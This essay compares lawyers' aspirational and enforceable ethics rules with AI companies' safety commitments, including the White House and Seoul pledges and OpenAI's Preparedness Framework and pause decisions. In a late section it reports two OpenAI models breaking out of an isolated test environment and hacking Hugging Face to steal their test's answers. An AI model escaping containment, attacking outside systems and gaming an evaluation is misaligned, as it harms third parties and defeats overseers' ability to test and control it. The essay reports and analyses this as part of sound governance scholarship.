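The defects of the two-tier structure are only one possible reason for the change, and the ABA's own account barely relies on them. Robert Meserve, who wrote the Chair's Introduction after Kutak's death, doesn't blame the tiers and explains instead that piecemeal amendment would not have clarified lawyers' responsibilities enough "in light of changed conditions".

One of those conditions was Watergate. *Post-Watergate* (2013) cites charges against twenty-nine lawyers over the scandal, including aiding burglary, obstruction of justice and perjury. Ariens recalls that people laughed when John Dean, the former White House counsel, remarked at a televised hearing on how many lawyers were involved. According to the law firm Kutak Rock, many lawyers feared losing the right to regulate themselves.

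This explains why the ABA wanted to be seen writing a new code in 1977, but it does little to explain why the new code had one tier. Burglary and perjury were already crimes, and the lawyers who committed them did not do so because they confused Ethical Considerations with Disciplinary Rules.

Ariens (2014), in *The Agony of Modern Legal Ethics, 1970–1985*, argues that Watergate and lawyers' fears about their incomes broke up a broad but shallow consensus about the profession's ideals. Lawyers who disagree about what a good lawyer is will struggle to write a list of ideals, though, as Fuller argued, they may still agree on a minimum. This would be a good reason to drop the aspirational tier, although the 216 amendments suggest that lawyers could hardly agree on the minimum either.

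Another explanation is that legal ethics was turning into law anyway. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court struck down lawyers' minimum fee schedules and their ban on advertising. The Justice Department sued the ABA in 1976 for restraining trade through the Model Code, and dropped the case two years later, after the ABA promised to stop promoting the code or helping to enforce it. These cases gave the ABA good reason to treat its ethics code as legislation. Hazard later wrote that "fraternal norms" had become "a body of judicially enforced regulations", though their core content had hardly changed since 1908.

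Schneyer doubts that the story is that simple. The ABA's president already wanted states to adopt the Canons as law in 1908. Fewer states adopted them than later adopted the Model Code, but this may only be because state supreme courts seldom used their rulemaking power at the time. States went on to punish lawyers under the Canons anyway, so legal ethics had long been partly law, and the reformers of 1983 were mostly changing the text to match that practice.

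Schneyer describes the Model Rules as the product of politics within a private lawmaking group, where lawyers from different kinds of practice fought for rules that suited them. The trial lawyers' association, which objected to any weakening of lawyers' duty to their clients, published a rival code. The bar counsel proposed their own amended Disciplinary Rules. Small-firm lawyers defeated a rule that would have allowed partnerships with nonlawyers by warning that department stores could start selling legal services.

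The fight over free legal work shows how this pressure weakened the rules. An August 1979 draft would have made unpaid work in the public interest compulsory. When the trade press published it, lawyers were furious. Some argued that they had no more duty to represent the poor than grocers had to feed them, and a few called the proposal unconstitutional peonage. By January 1980, the commission had reduced it to a requirement that lawyers report their free work each year, with no minimum number of hours. Lawyers were still furious, so the commission dropped the reporting requirement too. People who endorse an ideal may oppose the same words once there is a penalty attached.

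Politics explains much of what the Model Rules require, but less about their format. The delegates voted on the format separately, a year before the main dispute over content, and approved it by a wide margin. The commission had pressed ahead with the format despite organized opposition, so it was probably not a concession to a powerful faction. Most likely, Watergate gave the ABA a reason to reopen the code; Kutak, Hazard and Patterson wanted a document that worked as law; and the blurred line between the tiers gave them good arguments for it.

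### Bad drafting or a bad idea?

Most of the Model Code's faults were in its drafting. An editor could have rewritten EC 1-1 as a goal, deleted the Ethical Considerations that repeated rules, and taken the "appearance of impropriety" out of the Disciplinary Rules. The worst mistake was putting serious misconduct, such as writing oneself into a client's will, only in the aspirational tier. Iowa corrected that with a single amendment and kept both tiers. States that left out the statement distinguishing the tiers never tried the ABA's design, so their experience is poor evidence against it.

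The 1969 drafters might have had reasons for these choices, but it is hard to find out. Schneyer reports that someone deliberately destroyed their internal papers from the process.

Kutak thought, more generally, that ideals tend to become enforceable however they are drafted, and Behnke is the obvious evidence for this. But if Bowman is right that Indiana's view was the more common one, most courts respected the line between ideals and rules. And in both Iowa and Minnesota, the court enforced a sentence about a specific act that could be checked, a lawyer's drafting of a will that benefited him. Neither court punished anyone for lacking the "higher motivation" of EC 6-5, or for failing to bring the bar up to the highest standards. Ideals that describe a specific, checkable act are most likely to turn into rules, which suggests that drafters should either make them rules openly or leave them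 out.

Removing the Ethical Considerations probably would not have saved Behnke either. Oregon's Supreme Court had reprimanded a lawyer for similar conduct in 1969, because "[a]ny lawyer should know, without being told" to withdraw when a client wants to leave him something in a will. Courts in Ohio and Arizona had also disciplined lawyers for it. An Ethical Consideration is the most convenient basis for punishing a lawyer whose conduct appalls a court, but without one the court will probably find another.

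The ABA could label a provision aspirational, but state courts decided what the label meant and had the power to ignore it. Better drafting can reduce this problem but not remove it, because the ideals in a two-tier document stay unenforceable only if whoever enforces the document agrees not to enforce them. An AI company takes a similar risk when it puts its goals in a safety framework that the law obliges it to follow.

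## Where the ideals went, and professions that kept two tiers

The ABA cut the Ethical Considerations in 1983, but some of their ideals survived in the Model Rules. Twenty-five years later, Niehoff found them in the preamble, in the comments, and in several rules that states use to discipline lawyers. He doesn't object to ideals, but he thinks a disciplinary document should give lawyers full and fair notice of what they have to do, and some of these rules are worded as requirements but express aspirations.

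### Hopes written as commands

The preamble is the mildest case. Its fourth paragraph says that a lawyer "should be competent, prompt, and diligent", though the rules that follow make all three compulsory. Two paragraphs later, it uses the same "should" for improving the law and strengthening legal education, which no rule requires. Someone who read only the preamble couldn't tell which of these responsibilities can end a lawyer's career if neglected. Niehoff concedes that this matters little in practice, because the preamble is only an introduction.

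Rule 1.14, a more serious case, covers clients with a diminished capacity to make decisions, such as people with dementia. Lawyers "shall" maintain "a normal client-lawyer relationship" with these clients as far as reasonably possible. The Model Code had left this subject to its Ethical Considerations. In February 1983, the New York State Bar Association asked the ABA to change "shall" to "should", arguing that the sentence was a guide to sensible practice and should not be a basis for discipline or malpractice claims. The Kutak Commission replied that the standard was already flexible, and the proposal lost a voice vote.

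Niehoff sides with New York. He argues that lawyers have very different ideas of what is normal, and that if "normal" only means following the other rules, the sentence adds nothing. He would move it to the comments and phrase it as encouragement. This goes a little too far. A lawyer who never speaks to a client with mild dementia and takes every instruction from her son has plainly not gone as far as reasonably possible, and a disciplinary board could say so. But the rule gives little help to a conscientious lawyer who wants to know where discipline begins.

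The rule on diligence became more confusing over time. Rule 1.3 requires "reasonable diligence and promptness", a modest standard. In February 1983, the American College of Trial Lawyers proposed replacing "reasonable diligence" with "zeal", which suggested strong motivation and extraordinary effort. The proposal failed, but that August the ABA put zeal in the comment, which said a lawyer "should" act with commitment, dedication and zeal. A reader could still take the rule as a low minimum and the comment as a high ideal. In 2001, an ABA commission called Ethics 2000 recommended changing "should" to "must", and the ABA agreed.

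Zeal is more than reasonable diligence, so the comment now seems to set a higher standard than the rule for how hard a lawyer must work. Under the Model Rules, however, comments are only guides to interpretation, and the text of each rule is authoritative.

In practice, the lower answer may be the one that counts. *More Than Just "Don'ts"* (Gartin, 2020) shows that Iowa copied the "must" into its own comment. In 2012, the Iowa Supreme Court found that a lawyer, Van Ginkel, had violated the diligence rule by letting a fairly simple estate run well past a three-year deadline, with seven delinquencies. The court relied on his "consistent failure" to do the work, and repeated that one missed deadline does not typically break the rule. This standard is close to the ABA's 1973 definition of neglect and much less demanding than zeal. The court had suspended Behnke for breaching a "should", but it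 apparently did not rely on the "must" in Van Ginkel's case.

Under Rule 2.1, lawyers "may" raise moral, economic, social and political considerations when advising a client. A permission normally makes an exception to a prohibition, but no rule had ever prohibited lawyers from doing this. Niehoff traces the sentence to an Ethical Consideration that called such advice "often desirable", and he finds the old wording easier to understand.

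Drafters who wanted to get rid of aspirations oddly kept writing them. Niehoff considers several explanations, the most interesting being that lawyers regulate themselves. When a profession announces the least its members must do to stay out of trouble, the result is "something of an embarrassment", and its members want to add something better. An AI company that writes its own safety framework has the same temptation.

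### Rule 6.1 and the fifty hours

The drafters openly wrote one rule, Rule 6.1, as an aspiration. It covers pro bono work, which is free legal work, mostly for people who can't afford a lawyer. The 1983 version said that a lawyer "should render public interest legal service", but not how much. The ABA added a number in 1993. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 6.1 Voluntary Pro Bono Publico Service* uses the current wording, which says that every lawyer has a "professional responsibility" to serve people who can't pay and "should aspire to render at least 50 hours" a year. States can choose another number, and Massachusetts's *Rule 6.1 Voluntary Pro Bono Publico* sets the goal at 25 hours.

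The fifty-hour standard has remained a goal, even though it is specific and easy to check, and a disciplinary board might have started enforcing it as Iowa enforced the sentence about wills. The wording is probably part of the reason, since the title calls the service voluntary and a comment in the ABA's version says that the ABA does not intend disciplinary enforcement. Lawyers had also strongly opposed compulsory free work in 1979.

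Most lawyers don't reach the goal. Faith-Slaker (2018), in *Supporting Justice*, reports an ABA survey of almost 50,000 lawyers in 24 states about their free work in 2016. 20% had done 50 hours or more, and 48% had done none. The mean was 36.9 hours but the median was 3, because a minority of lawyers did most of the free work. The response rate was 7.3%, and lawyers who do free work are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so the true share who reached 50 hours may well be lower.

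A newer ABA survey of more than 19,000 lawyers had similar results. According to Law360's *Many Attorneys Not Meeting ABA's 50-Hour Pro Bono Goal*, more than half of them did some free work in 2022, but about a third did between one and twenty hours. More than 55% said that lack of time discouraged them most.

The goal may still be useful. In the 2016 survey, lawyers ranked ethical obligations and professional duties just behind helping people in need among their reasons for doing free work, and Rule 6.1 may have contributed to that. Testing this would require knowing how much free work they would have done without the rule, which neither survey can show.

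### Making lawyers report their hours

Some states have kept pro bono hours voluntary but made lawyers report them. Florida was the first, in 1993, according to the Daily Journal's *California joins other states in asking lawyers about pro bono work*. *Pro Bono* (2008), a blog post about Illinois's decision to do the same, says the hope is that lawyers will do more when they see others doing it.

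The same post describes a dramatic initial increase in participation in Florida, but the increase didn't last. The Florida Bar News later reported that only 52% of the state's lawyers had been meeting its goals since 2000, even though Florida asks for just 20 hours or a $350 donation. Over the same period, the number of lawyers volunteering through legal aid organizations fell 30%. A growing number of lawyers also weren't filing their reports.

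Maryland has better data, because more than 97% of its lawyers have filed every year since reporting began there in 2002. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *Longitudinal Analysis of Pro Bono Reporting 2002* (2019) gives these figures for full-time lawyers:

| Year | Did at least 50 hours | Did any free work |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 17.7% | 58.3% |
| 2003 | 22.9% | 57.9% |
| 2005 | 23.3% | 56.8% |
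| 2010 | 23.1% | 58.8% |
| 2017 | 19.0% | 52.1% |

The jump between 2002 and 2003 may be an artifact of the data rather than an effect of reporting. Over the same period, the share of lawyers who named litigation as their main field rose from 8.1% to 13.6%, and the share in government work rose from 4.3% to 7.4%. The profession can't have changed that much in twelve months, so the first year's data were probably incomplete. From 2003 onward, the share of lawyers who reached 50 hours barely moved for several years and then fell.

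The profession was changing too, so the decline doesn't show that reporting failed. More lawyers were working for the government, where many can't take outside clients, and fewer had offices in Maryland. Total free hours rose by 16.6%, while the number of lawyers rose by 31%. Without figures from before 2002 or from a similar state that didn't require reports, nobody can say what would have happened without the requirement. Still, if reporting had a large and lasting effect, there would probably be some sign of it after fifteen years.

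The reporting duty has worked very well. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *Current Status of Pro Bono Service Among Maryland Lawyers* (2025) reports that, for the year ending in June 2024, the state sent lawyers repeated reminders, and the Supreme Court of Maryland then suspended 109 who still had not filed the report or met another annual requirement. Only 18.2% of full-time lawyers based in the state did 50 hours of pro bono work that year, and the rest faced no penalty. Maryland has attached an enforceable minimum to an aspirational goal while keeping the two distinct. The arrangement gives the public an unusually clear view of how far lawyers fall short of the goal, but it doesn't seem to narrow the gap.

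California has passed a law requiring lawyers to report their pro bono hours when they renew their licenses. OneJustice's *2025 California Pro Bono Report* (2025) welcomes the law mainly as a source of data, which is a realistic expectation.

New York has turned the 50 hours into a requirement, but only for people applying for a law license, who do the work once before they become lawyers. The Pro Bono Institute's *Mandatory Pro Bono Continues to Face Challenges* calls it the only state to do this. For lawyers who already have a license, the hours remain an aspirational goal.

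### Separate creeds

Other ideals moved out of the rules. Ariens recounts that the 1983 meeting that adopted the Model Rules also included a showcase on professional independence, amid worries that lawyers had become mere agents of their clients. Bar leaders came to speak of a "professionalism" crisis and responded by writing creeds.

In mid-1989, Texas lawyers approved disciplinary rules adapted from the Model Rules. That November, the state's two highest courts adopted the Texas Lawyer's Creed, which they described as "primarily aspirational". Texas had rebuilt the ABA's 1969 design as two separate documents, so readers could no longer confuse a rule with an aspiration. By 2015, 123 courts and lawyers' organizations had adopted creeds. Ariens thinks that most Texas lawyers ignore both the rules and the creed, though he offers this only as an impression.

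Ideals can be enforced even when they are kept in a separate document. The Texas courts relied mainly on voluntary compliance and peer pressure, but their order allowed judges to enforce the creed when necessary through powers they already had. South Carolina included a civility pledge in its lawyers' oath. In 2011, its Supreme Court held that a lawyer had broken the oath by sending an opposing lawyer an email about that lawyer's daughter, and rejected his argument that the oath was too vague.

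Florida went furthest in enforcing ideals. In 2013, its Supreme Court created a procedure for complaints about unprofessional conduct, which it defined as substantial or repeated violations of several documents, including the state bar's creed and one titled "Ideals and Goals of Professionalism". Kutak had warned that aspirational standards tend to become enforceable rules, and the Florida court openly made that change.

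Michigan wrote courtesy into its rules, and Niehoff describes how they were applied to Geoffrey Fieger, a well-known trial lawyer. Fieger had made crude remarks on the radio about the appeals judges who overturned a verdict he had won. In 2006, the Michigan Supreme Court held that he had violated two rules, one against discourteous conduct toward a court and one requiring courtesy and respect for everyone in the legal process. The opinion ended by quoting an old Ohio decision that described a lawyer as "a priest at the altar of justice".

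A federal judge ruled in 2007 that the two rules were unconstitutionally vague and overbroad. An appeals court threw out this ruling in 2009 because Fieger lacked standing to sue, so the court never decided whether the rules were valid. Vagueness in an ideal does no harm as long as nobody enforces it, but once someone does, a lawyer who wants to criticize a judge has to guess how much courtesy the state requires.

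### Psychologists, accountants and solicitors

The American Psychological Association (APA) still has both tiers in one code and separates them more firmly than the ABA did. The code opens with five general principles, such as integrity and justice, which the APA describes as aspirational. The numbered ethical standards that follow are enforceable. The ABA had let tribunals use its Ethical Considerations to interpret the rules. Under the APA's code, psychologists should consider the principles when deciding what to do, but the principles should not be a basis for sanctions. The association can expel a member who breaks a standard, and state licensing boards, many of which use the same standards, can take away a psychologist's license.

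The line between the tiers has held fairly well, but the APA's 2002 code put an important limit in the wrong tier. The unenforceable introduction said that a psychologist who couldn't resolve a conflict between ethical duties and the law might obey the law "in keeping with basic principles of human rights". The enforceable standard on the same subject left those words out. Critics argued that psychologists who helped with abusive interrogations of terrorism suspects could use the standard to defend themselves. In 2010, the APA amended it so that nobody could use it to justify violating human rights. Iowa had fixed its sentence about wills in a similar way. In both cases the drafters had treated a minimum as an ideal, and clearly labeling the ideals made the mistake worse, because people then knew they could not be punished for ignoring them.

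The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has a similar structure, with broad principles followed by rules that members must comply with. The institute and the state accounting societies investigate complaints together and can expel a member, but only a state board can revoke a license. Integrity and objectivity appear in both tiers, as principles and as the subject of a rule. This overlap does less harm than it did in the Model Code, because accountants can look up the specific acts the rule prohibits, such as knowingly misrepresenting facts.

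The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates English solicitors, tried a different arrangement in 2011. Its new handbook set mandatory principles and mandatory "outcomes", such as treating clients fairly, and listed optional "indicative behaviours" under the outcomes. One was agreeing with the client on an appropriate level of service, including how often they would be in touch. Doing this gave a solicitor some evidence of having treated the client fairly, but a solicitor could also try to show it in another way.

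This roughly inverted the ABA's design, because the broad statements were binding and the specific ones were optional. The scheme let firms choose their own methods, but a cautious solicitor had good reason to treat the optional behaviors as rules, since following them was the safest way to prove compliance with a requirement as vague as fairness. The regulator dropped the optional behaviors in November 2019, when it replaced the handbook with shorter codes and put its detailed advice in separate guidance.

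### Programmers and engineers

Computing has no general licensing system, so its codes have less force. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, can expel a member for violating its code, but the member can keep writing software. The principles in its current code, from 2018, are meant both to inspire members and to serve as the basis for action against those who violate them, so the code doesn't really have two tiers.

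The ACM had already taken part in one attempt to separate the tiers. In the 1990s, it worked with the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineering association, on a code for software engineers. Davis (2007), who took part in the drafting as a philosopher, reports in *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics* that the distinction between aspirational and mandatory provisions "proved unworkable". The drafters could agree on what they could reasonably ask of software engineers, but not on what to encourage beyond that. Some drafters put high-minded provisions into early versions, but members of the two societies edited these out when polled.

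This supports Fuller's claim that people can agree on a minimum without agreeing on an ideal. But the evidence is weak because few people took part. One survey during the drafting appeared in magazines with perhaps 100,000 subscribers and received just over sixty ballots.

The drafters also struggled to call any provision unenforceable. They rejected formal discipline, but a software engineer could always tell a colleague that she was violating the code. Davis concludes that the only sensible distinction was between ethical rules, which people enforce through conscience and peer pressure, and law-like rules, which institutions enforce through formal procedures. On this view, the distinction depends on who will act on a provision, and drafters can't settle that by calling the provision an aspiration.

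Davis also advises keeping the writing of a code separate from any discussion of licensing. He compares two American engineering codes. The National Society of Professional Engineers designed its code for the state boards that license engineers. The code of ABET, which accredits university engineering programs, was not written for licensing and demands more. Davis thinks much of the difference comes from how people expected to use them, since a licensing code may have to allow conduct that a code for personal guidance can discourage.

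He doesn't compare the codes provision by provision, and two organizations with different members might have written different codes anyway. But the explanation is plausible, because people who expect formal discipline may oppose provisions they would otherwise support, as the ABA's lawyers did over free legal work. An AI company that expects a regulator to hold it to its safety framework has the same reason to promise less.

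## What AI companies have promised and how far they kept it

The ABA wrote the Model Code, state supreme courts adopted or changed it, and disciplinary boards and judges applied it. An AI company writes its own safety promises, interprets them, judges whether it has kept them, and amends them when it wants to. John Behnke could at least argue about EC 5-5 in front of judges who didn't work for him or his accusers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The same group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, with oversight from a board committee.

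A company's promise also differs from a lawyers' code because it binds the firm rather than each licensed individual. A lawyer who neglects clients can lose the license to practice, and no employer can override that. AI developers need no license, so no professional body can stop a company that breaks its framework, or the executive who approved the breach, from continuing to develop AI.

Lawyers in the same state compete under the same rules, so one who turns away a client because of a conflict of interest knows that a rival with the same conflict must do the same. But an AI company that delays a model under its own framework may lose customers to a competitor that promised less, so it has a reason to make its promises depend on what competitors do.

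Lawyers and courts gradually worked out what "neglect" meant through many disciplinary cases. AI companies have rarely had to apply the strictest parts of their frameworks, so they have no comparable body of decisions to clarify phrases like "sufficiently minimize".

Some of these differences are useful. A company can correct a badly drafted promise in days, and its staff know its models better than a court would. But it can just as quickly remove a promise that has become inconvenient, and outsiders may be unable to tell the removal from a correction.

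### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Most of the commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), combine a broad aim with at least one act that someone could check.

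| Subject | Wording that states an aim | What someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) | "advancing this area of research" | Whether the company has internal and external teams test each major new model |
| Information sharing | "Work toward information sharing" | Whether it has joined or set up a forum for this |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | "Invest in cybersecurity" | Whether it limits access to staff who need it and has a program to detect insider threats |
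| Outside reports of flaws | "Incent third-party discovery" | Whether it offers bounties or prizes, or adds AI to an existing bug bounty program |
| Marking AI-generated content | "agree to develop robust mechanisms" | Whether new systems mark audio and images, once the mechanism exists |
| Public reporting | None | Whether it publishes a report on each significant new model |
| Research on societal risks | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | Very little |
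| Society's greatest challenges | "agree to support research and development" | Very little |

In the July version, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any on the market. Under a literal reading, a company could release a model slightly weaker than the most powerful one on the market without testing it or publishing a report. In September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. The commitment on marking content covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one.

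*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories. The researchers turned each of 30 phrases from the commitments into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company had an insider threat program. They looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their coauthors.

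The average score across the 30 questions was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) Those eleven may still have protected their models. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish information, and companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. Some signatories also largely don't develop models, so they had little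 to secure.

The companies also scored poorly on encouraging outside reports of flaws, averaging 34.4%, but this may understate how many kept their promise. They had promised either to offer bounties, contests or prizes, or to add their AI systems to an existing bug bounty program. The study scored these as two separate questions, so a company that did only one of them had kept its promise but could still score only 50%. Eight companies scored zero, so on the study's evidence the other eight had kept the promise as written.

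The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated content, but many companies earned their points by default because they don't make audio or images. The eight that do averaged 83.9%. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of an industry group that develops a content-labeling standard, so they might have adopted labels even without promising the White House they would.

For the vaguest commitments, Wang and colleagues had to decide what "advance privacy" or "protect children" meant. They chose a lenient standard and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers doubt that commitments this broad mean much.

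An earlier check used different evidence but reached similar conclusions. In 2024, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies' answers showed progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

Neither check could establish how much the commitments changed what companies did, because a company that already tested its models before July 2023 could sign, change nothing and score well. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor compliance. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it. This would take little effort and would make part of every vague commitment specific, since anyone can check whether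 a company has published a report.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit are narrower and more demanding. The text, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains one promise that is easy to test. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025.

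Other parts set requirements for what the framework has to contain. Companies "will" set out thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explicit processes for what to do if a model reaches them. A reader can check whether a framework includes these, but it is harder to judge whether they are any good. Companies will also assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, so they can decide when the earlier assessments are needed. The promise to "continually invest" in their ability to meet the commitments is an aim, because it includes no minimum amount.

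In their most important promise, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. This looks like an enforceable minimum, since it rules out a specific act. The commitment is also unilateral. It applies regardless of what competitors do, with no exception for a company that is falling behind.

But the company sets the threshold, estimates the risk and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. If a company finds that its new model could help with a serious cyberattack, it could conclude that its safeguards reduce the risk just enough, or that it originally set the threshold too low. Either way, it could release the model without breaking its promise as written. The drafters seem to have noticed this problem, because they added a note at the end that it "should be possible to assess whether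 thresholds have been breached". The vague thresholds in many frameworks hardly meet that standard.

Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, but they have to explain the changes publicly and give their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without clear justification. Their examples include revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind that replaced a firm statement with "may". Both xAI and Google signed at Seoul, so if they gave no reasons for those revisions, they broke their promise to explain such changes.

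At least eight of the twenty eventual signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework, since only twelve companies had published one ten months after it. Four of the twenty had little time to prepare, because the British government added them to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), only on February 7, 2025, days before the deadline. But even if none of those four had published a framework ten months after the deadline, at least four of the original sixteen hadn't either.

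The companies that published frameworks kept the dated promise, but a published framework can still commit a company to very little. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best existing practice on each criterion.

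These scores may be a little unfair to a young industry, since the criteria come from older industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. The scores also measure what companies wrote, not what they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted the absence of standardized audits, without which outsiders have few ways to compare the two.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

Most of the twelve frameworks are cautious about promising to stop. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. OpenAI's framework is more direct. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm,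 and Critical when it creates a new kind of risk.

The table below compares three provisions of the *Preparedness Framework* with one from a separate document that OpenAI wrote for regulators.

| Situation | Operative words | Kind of statement | Who decides, and what ends or relaxes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches High | "We do not deploy" it until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | A prohibition | OpenAI judges both the capability and the safeguards |
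| A model reaches Critical | "halt further development" | A command | It ends once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
| OpenAI expects to reach Critical | "we expect to further update" the framework first | A forecast | OpenAI can be wrong without breaking a promise |
| Remaining risks are too high (regulators' document) | The model "is not deployed unless" OpenAI adds safeguards | A prohibition | OpenAI judges what is acceptable |

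The halt in the second row is less strict than it appears, because it lasts only until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard", which it can do by writing them down. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks of a Critical model during development, so OpenAI can't write a standard and then ignore it. But once it has written one, it can resume development as soon as it decides that its safeguards are sufficient.

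The framework also has an escape clause, which lets the author of a commitment relax it in stated circumstances. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. These conditions make the clause fairly close to Fuller's exception for a person whose neighbor plainly refuses to reciprocate. An unannounced change would also be an obvious breach if discovered. The clause still fits awkwardly with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for competitors' behavior, though companies may consider other developers' models when they estimate risk.

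OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The new version dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical role in its work, and allowed the release of High models with sufficient safeguards. Outside experts disagreed about the revision, with some praising its clearer risk categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, also finds the new structure more sensible, but says the text "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI has to be in its safeguards.

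In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its regulatory obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. The newer document describes its top tier of cyber risk in almost the same words as the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical threshold, but its safeguards section restricts only deployment and doesn't repeat the promise to halt development. It does cover less severe harms, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI thus put its strictest command in the voluntary document, whereas Texas lawyers put their commands in the disciplinary rules and their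 ideals in a separate creed.

### Three tests of the framework

In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the protections its framework required against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could.

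The wording can be read either way. The framework's table describes the risks of each capability in one column and lists the required safeguards in another. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, is in the risk column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, without that condition. A critic can reasonably argue that the requirement applies as written, and OpenAI that a safeguard should apply only where the risk exists. A court could settle such a dispute, as Iowa's did with EC 5-5, but here OpenAI's reading prevailed because nobody else had the power to decide.

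A more serious dispute followed in July. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought this met the Critical threshold. One of them, Tyler Johnson, the founder of a group that monitors AI companies, thought "a plain reading" of the framework supported that conclusion.

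Johnson also saw how OpenAI might disagree. A model can reach the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this attack were severe enough. A model can also reach it by carrying out a novel attack strategy against a well-protected target, given only a general goal. This second test has no severity requirement, but people could still dispute what counts as novel and how well protected Hugging Face was. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. It later called another model its first at that level, so it evidently thought these models were not.

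On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold, and that it was pausing any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic's policy had contained a pledge to pause, but the company removed it in February.

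OpenAI said on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued because that work met the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra, as its *Safety overview* confirms.

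Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how its framework is read, and the text doesn't make clear which reading is correct. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra in early August, when it could no longer rule out the Critical threshold, until it had specified suitable safeguards. It didn't stop all development, and it was still working out some of the new security requirements over the following weeks. But the requirement to halt applies to models that have reached the threshold, and OpenAI didn't confirm that Astra had done so until September 1. By then it considered the safeguards sufficient, so on this reading it never had to halt. OpenAI could also argue that it specified its safeguards when it announced them on August 7.

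OpenAI's own practice gives the strict reading some support. According to its document for regulators, the company has, "out of an abundance of caution", treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. If it applied the same approach to Astra, the duty to halt began in early August.

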